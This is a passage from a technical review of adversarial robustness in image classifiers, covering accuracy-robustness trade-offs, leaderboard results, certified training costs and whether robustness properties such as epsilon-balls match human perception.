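The two logics made the network almost equally hard to attack, but the fuzzy-logic network made 4.5 times as many errors as the DL2 network. Most of its lost accuracy therefore came from the choice of loss and was not necessary for robustness. For each kind of training, Flinkow and colleagues reported the epoch among the last ten with the highest product of the three percentages, so a different weighting could have picked a more accurate network. They also did not run a verifier, so there may be violations that the attack missed.

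Their second experiment used a controller for a small gliding drone, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a straight downward path. The network receives six measurements of its speed, angle and position, and returns a number between 0.181 and 0.193 that sets the centre of mass. Flinkow and colleagues trained it on four properties, one at a time:

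1. Far above the path, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. Close to the path and at a suitable angle, the output stays between 0.184 and 0.190.
3. Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches the drone up.
4. Close to the path, the output moves by at most 0.3 times as far as the input (Lipschitz robustness).

The table gives the root-mean-square error as a share of the output range. With ordinary training, this error was 3.0%.

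| Property | Ordinary: survives attack | DL2: error | DL2: survives attack | Fuzzy: error | Fuzzy: survives attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 5.5% | 98.4% | 5.7% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 8.6% | 95.3% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 9.7% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 71.9% | 18.0% | 93.8% |

The error roughly doubled for property 1 and grew five- to sixfold for property 4. For property 2, the table shows the result shared by three of the four fuzzy logics. The fourth gave a survival rate of 85.9% and an error of 9.4%. All the survival rates are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 test inputs. If so, the gap between 95.3% and 92.2% is a difference of two inputs.

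A controller that always returned 0.187 would satisfy all four properties but would never steer. Training can therefore reduce violations partly by pulling every output towards the middle of the range, which raises the error. The ordinary network also violated property 3 on every random sample, which suggests that the property conflicts with the training data. If so, some of the added error comes from that conflict, whether the property or the data is right.

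### Can the loss be unavoidable?

A better loss function might eliminate the drop in accuracy from robustness training, unless accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task with this conflict in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Because this is more accurate than the strong feature, an accurate classifier will rely on the weak features.

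For a positive example, an attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this task. One can see why by counting 1,000 examples:

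- The strong feature is right in 950 examples and wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it gets at least 40 of the 50 right. To do so, it has to follow the weak features against the strong one.
- The attacker reverses the weak features in the 950. Each now looks just like one of the 50 odd examples from the opposite class, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other.
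- The classifier follows the weak features in at least 80% of such cases, so it gets at least 760 of the 950 wrong.
- The attacked versions of the 50 odd examples look like ordinary examples of the wrong class, so they add nothing. At most 190 correct answers remain, or 19%.

A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Giving up the last few points of standard accuracy can therefore make a classifier much more robust. More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the task itself.

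Experiments with real images fit this account in part. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while robust training did not. They also found that adversarial training can raise standard accuracy when training examples are few, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, the ordinary network became more accurate than the robust one.

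Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to a network's last layer. A last layer that reacts strongly to small differences in its input features can separate similar classes, but an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity. Wang replaced the usual last layer with one that compares the features' distances to a typical example of each class. Without adversarial training, the new network kept far more of its accuracy under small attacks. However, Wang argues that the lower sensitivity makes such layers worse at telling classes apart.

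### The reply from real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. If this distance is more than 2ε, the ε-balls around training images from different classes don't overlap.

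| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures for the last two data sets exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Test images were even farther from training images of other classes.

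Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker changes inputs by less than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its classification stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual attack radius.

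The proof requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but a real classifier has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured data sets and not the underlying distributions. This gap matters more than they concede, because a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two examples almost always differ a lot in at least one feature. In a sample of 50,000 examples, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes would be about 4, some 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. Yet a trade-off still provably exists in that task, because the noise is unbounded and the underlying classes overlap.

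The separation of real images therefore rules out only the simplest explanation, that the ε-balls of different classes overlap. A network may still be unable to learn to be both accurate and robust from the available images. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, since the most robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two methods and improved both standard and robust accuracy. If they are right, more data and better training should raise both.

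### Where the best networks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if a stronger attack succeeds. Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, uses a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks that lead the leaderboard. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

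| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% / 0.0% | – |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues (2018 entry) | 87.14% / 44.04% | – |
| Best leaderboard entry | 93.68% / 73.71% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS (robust and ordinary network combined) | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues | 95.76% / 74.97% | 82.45% / 44.07% |

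Since 2018, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points and standard accuracy by 6 to 9. The same networks improved on both measures, so the older ones were well short of any unavoidable limit. The transformer is even more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network in the first row, but the comparison favors the transformer because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained on far less data.

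MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one without further training. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, its standard accuracy is 7.9 points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is only 0.9 points lower. However, it has to run two large networks for every image.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter to make it misclassify. The CIFAR-10 leader has a natural error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%, so about three quarters of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

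*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates how much accuracy is lost to robustness by comparing all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The next table gives the average drop in standard accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and relative to the best ordinary network on record.

| Data set and attack | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Loss against similar architecture | Loss against best |
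|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Only two robust networks beat their matched ordinary network, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel concludes that the trade-off is much larger than individual papers convey and that authors should always report an ordinary baseline.

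The comparison with similar architectures gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary network may also have a better design. The estimate is still rough. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, and using only exact matches lowers the accuracy drop on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points. Many of the robust networks also trained on millions of generated images that the ordinary ones did not use. These images might have improved the ordinary networks too, in which case the true drop is larger.

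Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust network on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to its unusual activation step reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

### More data, larger networks and robust overfitting

The recent gains required a lot of data. The leading network on RobustBench trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and another 300 million generated images. Wu and colleagues measured how much generated images help by training the same transformer on different mixtures, using a pool of 50 million generated images.

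| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Much of the gain comes from reducing robust overfitting. A network overfits when it learns details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. In robust overfitting, it learns to resist attacks on its training images while its accuracy under attack on new images stagnates or falls. Long adversarial training on a small data set makes this worse. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting does not depend on a weak attack, so a stronger search during training will not prevent it.

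In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the generated images raised accuracy under attack by up to 16.9 points, which they attribute to less overfitting. The network also learns things from the new images that the original ones lack, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of overfitting alone.

Engineers without such data can stop early. One common recipe sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that does best. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. With a mixture of generated and real images, their networks were still improving after thousands of epochs:

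| Transformer | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Greater size and longer training raised both accuracies, as Yang and colleagues would predict. The two still differ by 21 points in the last row, and these results don't show whether that gap can close.

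Engineers can also lose accuracy without gaining robustness if they weight robustness too heavily in training. TRADES penalizes outputs that change under attack, and β sets the weight of that penalty. As Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, standard accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% by β = 6, so raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both. The best β in earlier work on convolutional networks was 5, so engineers have to search for it again when the architecture changes.

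### The price of a proof

Networks that a verifier can prove robust lose more accuracy than adversarially trained ones. The distillation method of Melis and colleagues allows a direct comparison, because an adversarially trained teacher and its certified student have the same architecture. The verifier did not prove any of the teachers robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

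| Data set | ε | Standard accuracy: teacher → student | Accuracy under AutoAttack: teacher → student | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% → 99.25% | 98.97% → 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% → 98.85% | 93.83% → 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% → 79.21% | 72.41% → 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% → 53.69% | 41.99% → 36.69% | 35.84% |
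| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% → 40.06% | 33.16% → 31.14% | 28.19% |

Training a network to be provably robust barely lowers its standard accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation radius, it lowers standard accuracy by 20 points more than adversarial training does, and the network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images.

The size of this loss depends on how much weight training gives the interval bound. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose, and certified accuracy rose at first too. Certified accuracy collapsed only when the weight fell below a certain level. Putting too much weight on the bound therefore lowers both standard and certified accuracy.

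Earlier studies compared methods at one setting each, often chosen by hand. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where no other setting improves one measure without worsening the other. They gave each method the same budget of 300 training runs per task. An optimization program chose the settings, including the learning rate, the training radius and the length of each training phase. To save time, the program ranked settings with fast, approximate proofs, and the team ran the full verifier only on the most promising networks.

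The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is an older method that computes interval bounds for the inner layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: as first published | Retuned | TinyImageNet, 1/255: as first published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021 version) | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% | 25.9% / 17.9% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
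| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.8% / 59.9% | 25.6% / 17.9% | 32.4% / 20.7% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% | 28.9% / 20.5% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 80.0% / 64.0% | 37.6% / 26.1% | 39.8% / 30.5% |

In the published figures, MTL-IBP beats SABR on TinyImageNet by 8.7 points in standard accuracy and 5.6 in certified accuracy. After tuning, SABR is the better choice for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined front and differ only modestly. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, retuned IBP matched the newest distillation method's certified accuracy of 94.0%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been limited, but that the newer methods improved results at small radii by more than earlier studies had shown, especially in standard accuracy.

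Their results weaken the case for distillation. The retuned SABR network in the table beats Melis and colleagues' TinyImageNet student on both measures, by 0.6 and 0.7 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody has tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly.

All these scores are probably too high, because the settings were chosen by accuracy on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this common practice to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every method's front was worse throughout at ε = 2/255, and the same was nearly true at ε = 8/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop, but an engineer with new data should still expect lower scores than the published ones.

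### How much computing does it take?

Adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because every attack step needs a gradient computation. Restarting the attack multiplies the number of steps. Flinkow and colleagues' MNIST experiment used 20 steps and 30 random restarts, which makes 600 gradient computations per attack, and their drone experiment used 50 steps and 80 restarts, which makes 4,000. All their experiments together took 26 hours and 37 minutes, although the networks were very small.

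The best scores require far more computation. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large group of Google's AI processors. It completed 10.3 updates per second for the base transformer and 3.2 for the large one. If an epoch covers as many images as the original training set, the base network's 2,000 epochs took about 2.6 hours and the large network's 10,000 epochs about 43 hours. The large network trained for about sixteen times as long and scored 3.7 points higher on robust accuracy and 1.4 points higher on standard accuracy. Architecture also matters, since the base transformer slightly outperformed a leading convolutional network that needs 1.8 times as many operations per image.

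Some methods use less computation to reach less ambitious targets. RobustBench lists You Only Propagate Once, a 2019 method designed for speed, at 87.20% standard and 44.83% robust accuracy. It does slightly better than the method of Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture, but its robust accuracy is almost 30 points below today's best.

Tuning and verification take up most of the computation in certified training. Kaulen and colleagues needed 300 training runs for each method on each task, and the full verifier then ran for 1,585 hours on SABR's CIFAR-10 networks at the smaller radius. The shorter time limit described earlier reduced this to 227 hours. Cutting the number of training runs did more harm than shortening the time limit, so an engineer with limited computing power would do better to reduce verification time first. Kaulen and colleagues warn that without such reductions,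 fair comparisons may be possible only for groups with very large computers.

### Losses that an average hides

An average loss in accuracy can be spread very unevenly across classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so the average loss of 7.6 points that Bunzel found means 760 additional errors. The average would be the same whether every class lost 7.6 points or one class lost 76 and the others lost none.

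The losses are likely to be larger for classes that resemble one another. A network can tell a car from a cat by overall shape, which a small perturbation hardly changes, but to tell a cat from a dog it may need fine details that adversarial training teaches it to ignore. Bunzel's figures are consistent with this explanation. At the same radius and with exactly matched architectures, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into ten times as many classes. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which may account for part of the difference.

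The leaderboard reports only averages, so an engineer who cares about a particular class, such as pedestrians, has to measure standard and robust accuracy for that class. With 1,000 test images of the class, each figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

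## What happens when the property itself is wrong?

Robust and certified accuracy count a network as correct when it gives an altered image the original's label. That label is correct only if the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. A property is too broad if its region contains inputs whose true label differs from the original's. It is too narrow if it leaves out alterations that will occur in use, and a single ε-ball can have both faults.

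### Too broad: excessive invariance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied excessive invariance, their term for the fault where a network's output stays the same when it should change. Ordinary adversarial examples change the network's output but not the true label, whereas the images in this study were altered so that people saw a different digit while the output stayed the same.

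When a property measures changes by pixel distance, it is hard to choose a radius that includes imperceptible changes but excludes those that change the correct label. In one photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change with a Euclidean size of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A property with a radius of 19 or more requires the network to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a property with a smaller radius does not cover the noise.

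A perfect measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

To measure the effect, the researchers altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 or 0.4. A program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius permitted. One of them also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

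| Radius | Altered by | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The usual radius for MNIST is 0.3, so for about a fifth of the digits, the standard property requires wrong answers on some nearby inputs. A better search could find more such digits. When people gave an altered image at this radius a different label from the original, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but networks trained at a range of radii also matched people's labels less often as the training radius increased.

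A mathematically correct proof that a network satisfies a property does not help if the property is wrong. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at this radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

MNIST does not show when a robustness radius is too large, because it contains only tidy, centred digits. A radius of 0.3 seems safe on this data set, since Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls with a radius of up to 0.37 around them do not overlap. But the images that lie between two classes are missing from both the training set and the test set, so a network can learn a rule that is accurate on MNIST, very robust, and wrong. For example,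 Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4, although it is presumably a poor guide to digits in general.

They tried to discourage such rules by also rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of example when a network trains on both at once, but not when it trains on one kind after the other. This requires people to label the training examples, because the earlier automatic method often produced wrong labels. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that slightly moving just a few CIFAR-10 training images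 can also introduce excessive invariance locally.

### Attacked photographs that people misread

MNIST's radius is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, the usual radius is 8/255, which most researchers assume is too small to change what a person sees. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption on their best network, whose robust accuracy of 73.71% was a record at the time. AutoAttack had defeated it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the originals.

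On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. The rest did not clearly show anything. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

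They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results. In the extrapolation, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the human figure. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible.

"Impossible" is too strong, because the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54/255 apart, so a classifier could keep the original label throughout every ball of radius 8/255 without contradiction. A network could exceed 90% by ignoring changes that people notice, as the certified MNIST network did, and the benchmark would count those answers as correct. The figure of about 90% is better read as a limit for networks that respond to images roughly as people do. Today's best networks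 reach about 75%, well below that limit.

The limit is also uncertain. The three raters came from the team that ran the study, so the sample is small and not very independent. They also misread some unaltered originals, so the attack does not explain all of their errors. AutoAttack tailored the images to one network, so another network would have a different set of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding a fixed list of images from the benchmark, but that list would need updating as networks change.

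*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives a little further evidence that perturbations within 8/255 can change what people see. A lecture audience looked at images attacked within this radius and chose the attacker's intended class, but the test was informal and the audience had only a few classes to choose from.

An engineer choosing ε should show people attacked images before training on them. Random noise is a poor substitute, because it can leave an image readable at a radius where a directed change alters the label. Attacks on an ordinary network are not enough either. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images attacked through a robust network misled people more than those attacked through an ordinary one. A radius may therefore look safe when training begins but be too large once the network has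 become robust. Their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images, which the network then learns with the wrong label.

### Too narrow: alterations outside the region

Making ε smaller reduces these errors, but the property then covers fewer inputs. Robustness often doesn't extend far beyond the region used in training. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 has very little robustness at ε = 0.4. They also cite three studies from 2019 in which making networks more robust to one kind of small perturbation made them less robust to others.

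A robustness proof for one measure of distance guarantees little under another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a proof at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, a proof at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of 0.5. Neither proof covers a rotation by a few degrees, which changes many pixels by large amounts.

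Networks can also react differently to alterations that look alike to people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a range of networks, some adversarially trained, on 14 alterations such as blur, frost and several types of noise. The types of noise affected people's accuracy similarly but affected the networks differently. A tester therefore cannot assume that a network that tolerates one type of noise will tolerate another.

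Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers on images far outside the ε-balls. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at ε = 4/255, and searched an image generator for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

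Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because in each comparison exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given person. Individual networks could still have stood out, but none did. A network that matched human perception would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower on average.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so the study doesn't show whether robust training helps or hurts here. They stress that none of the networks broke its robustness property, which does not apply to these pictures.

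In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found a similar gap. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was 90% confident in a chosen class, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Robust training therefore seems to remove many of the meaningless images that a network accepts, but far from all. Most of the images looked like noise, and recognizable animals appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks.

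### Regions that miss the test images

A property built from ε-balls may fail to cover ordinary inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set whose nearest training image is 0.53 away. That training image has an adversarial example only 0.2 away, so any ball around it that a verifier could prove safe must have a radius below 0.2 and cannot contain the test image. By the paper's count, proofs for the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover 0% of the test images.

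They therefore define the region by what happens inside the network. Each ReLU is either active or inactive for a given input. To build the pattern for a digit:

1. Run all the training images of that digit through the network.
2. Keep every ReLU that is active for at least a share δ of them, and every ReLU that is inactive for at least that share.
3. Ignore the rest.

An input follows the pattern if every ReLU that was kept is in the expected state. The property requires every input that follows the pattern for a 1 to get the label 1, however far it is from any training image.

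With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved this property for the digit 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) follow the pattern. With δ = 1, the pattern keeps fewer ReLUs, so 1,124 of the images of a 1 follow it. However, 8 images of other digits also follow it, and the proof fails even inside a small ball.

Across all ten digits at δ = 0.99, 78% of the test images follow their own digit's pattern, and 24 images follow a different digit's pattern. Geng and colleagues attribute these 24 cases to images that also look ambiguous to people. The remaining 22% or so follow no digit's pattern, so a system that relied on these patterns would have to check each input and treat about a fifth of ordinary digits as unproven. An adversarial example that breaks the pattern also falls outside the property, so the system would have to reject it rather than just classify it.

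More fundamentally, the pattern comes from the network under test. If the network has learned to recognize an 8 by counting bright pixels, its pattern for an 8 will include that mistake, and the proof will confirm the mistaken behaviour. Activation patterns describe what a network consistently does, which is useful for deciding when to trust it, but people still have to judge whether that behaviour is right. The results on CIFAR-10 are also weaker. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual radius for these proofs, adding the pattern made 3 of 7 cases provable, and each proof excluded only one wrong class.

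### Does a certificate make a network secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance from an input within which the network's answer stays the same. Researchers can check that answer in a published test because they know the correct label, but a deployed network receives inputs without labels. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

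They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, which makes attacks easier. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, even though the guarantee doesn't cover rotations or changes measured with a different distance metric.

The argument about altered inputs is weaker than it first appears. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the network receives an image with a certificate of at least ε. The original image must then lie inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker with a known limit, but reply that the answer may still be wrong. That is true, but a wrong answer is then a failure of accuracy, not of the certificate.

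Their stronger point is that real attackers do not have to stay within the limit. A burglar trying to fool a camera can wear a mask, which changes some pixels by more than 8/255. Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they predict that the false sense of security will outweigh the benefit. They do not test this prediction. An engineer can address much of their concern by stating the distance measure and radius next to every certificate, and by keeping the certificates from untrusted users.

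### Limits taken from human performance

If the aim is for a network to cope with whatever people can, we can measure what people can cope with. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) began with a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, of which 954 concern the image itself. From these they derived eight alterations, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. About 2,000 people then tried to recognize cars in altered photographs.

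The strength of an alteration is a poor guide to how much it disturbs people. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one hides it. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change in each image as

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value of 1 means that nothing survives.

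The experiment gives the largest Δ at which people still perform as well as on the original images. For frost, people's accuracy held up to Δ = 0.84, and they kept giving the same answer up to 0.91. The network's accuracy must therefore be no lower on images frosted up to Δ = 0.84 than on clear ones, and up to 0.91 it must keep its own answers as reliably as people do. These limits allow far greater changes than an ε-ball, and tests based on them found weaknesses that other methods had missed in 13 existing networks.

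Shen and colleagues repeated the approach with 7,718 people, 16 kinds of object and the 14 alterations above. No network matched people over the whole range from no visible change to complete distortion. They found that the gap is larger than it appears on a standard benchmark, which uses only five fixed strengths of each alteration and so leaves out much of the range.

This is the best-supported of the remedies, but it changes the kind of property. The requirements concern averages, so a network can meet them and still fail on a particular car in light frost. A verifier or a PGD search needs a condition that holds for every input in a region, and even at Δ = 0.84 nobody has shown that every image remains readable. The limits also depend on the experiment, in which Shen and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair. A driver usually has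 longer, so these limits may be too lenient for a car. VIF works for noise, blur and colour but not for rotations or other changes of shape.

For an alteration that VIF cannot handle, a tester can ask people to label the altered images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs partly covered by geometric patterns that caused some networks to fail. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. The patterns change many pixels greatly, so no small ε-ball around an original photograph would include the altered version, yet the original labels clearly still apply.

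### Altering the scene instead of the pixels

A property can also describe changes to what the picture shows. Seshia and colleagues propose starting from a description s of the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the state of the road. A rendering program R turns the description into an image. Semantic robustness then requires that, for all scenes s and s′,

if s is similar to s′, then f(R(s)) is similar to f(R(s′))

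Moving a pedestrian half a metre to the left is a small change to s but a large change in pixels. A property defined by the size of changes to s avoids the pineapple problem, because replacing a pedestrian with a post is a large change to s even if few pixels differ.

The difficulty then lies in R and in the meaning of "similar". The property covers only scenes that the program can draw, and a network may behave differently on real photographs. Moving a pedestrian half a metre can also matter a great deal if it takes them from the pavement into the road. Seshia and colleagues say that much work remains in defining such descriptions. Image generators can replace a hand-built renderer, but then the label becomes uncertain again, as it does in many generated tests. Reznik and colleagues needed 60 people to find out what their generated pictures showed.

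Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the renderer by using a second network inside the property. For a self-driving car, they train a network g to detect stop signs and require of the driving network f that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

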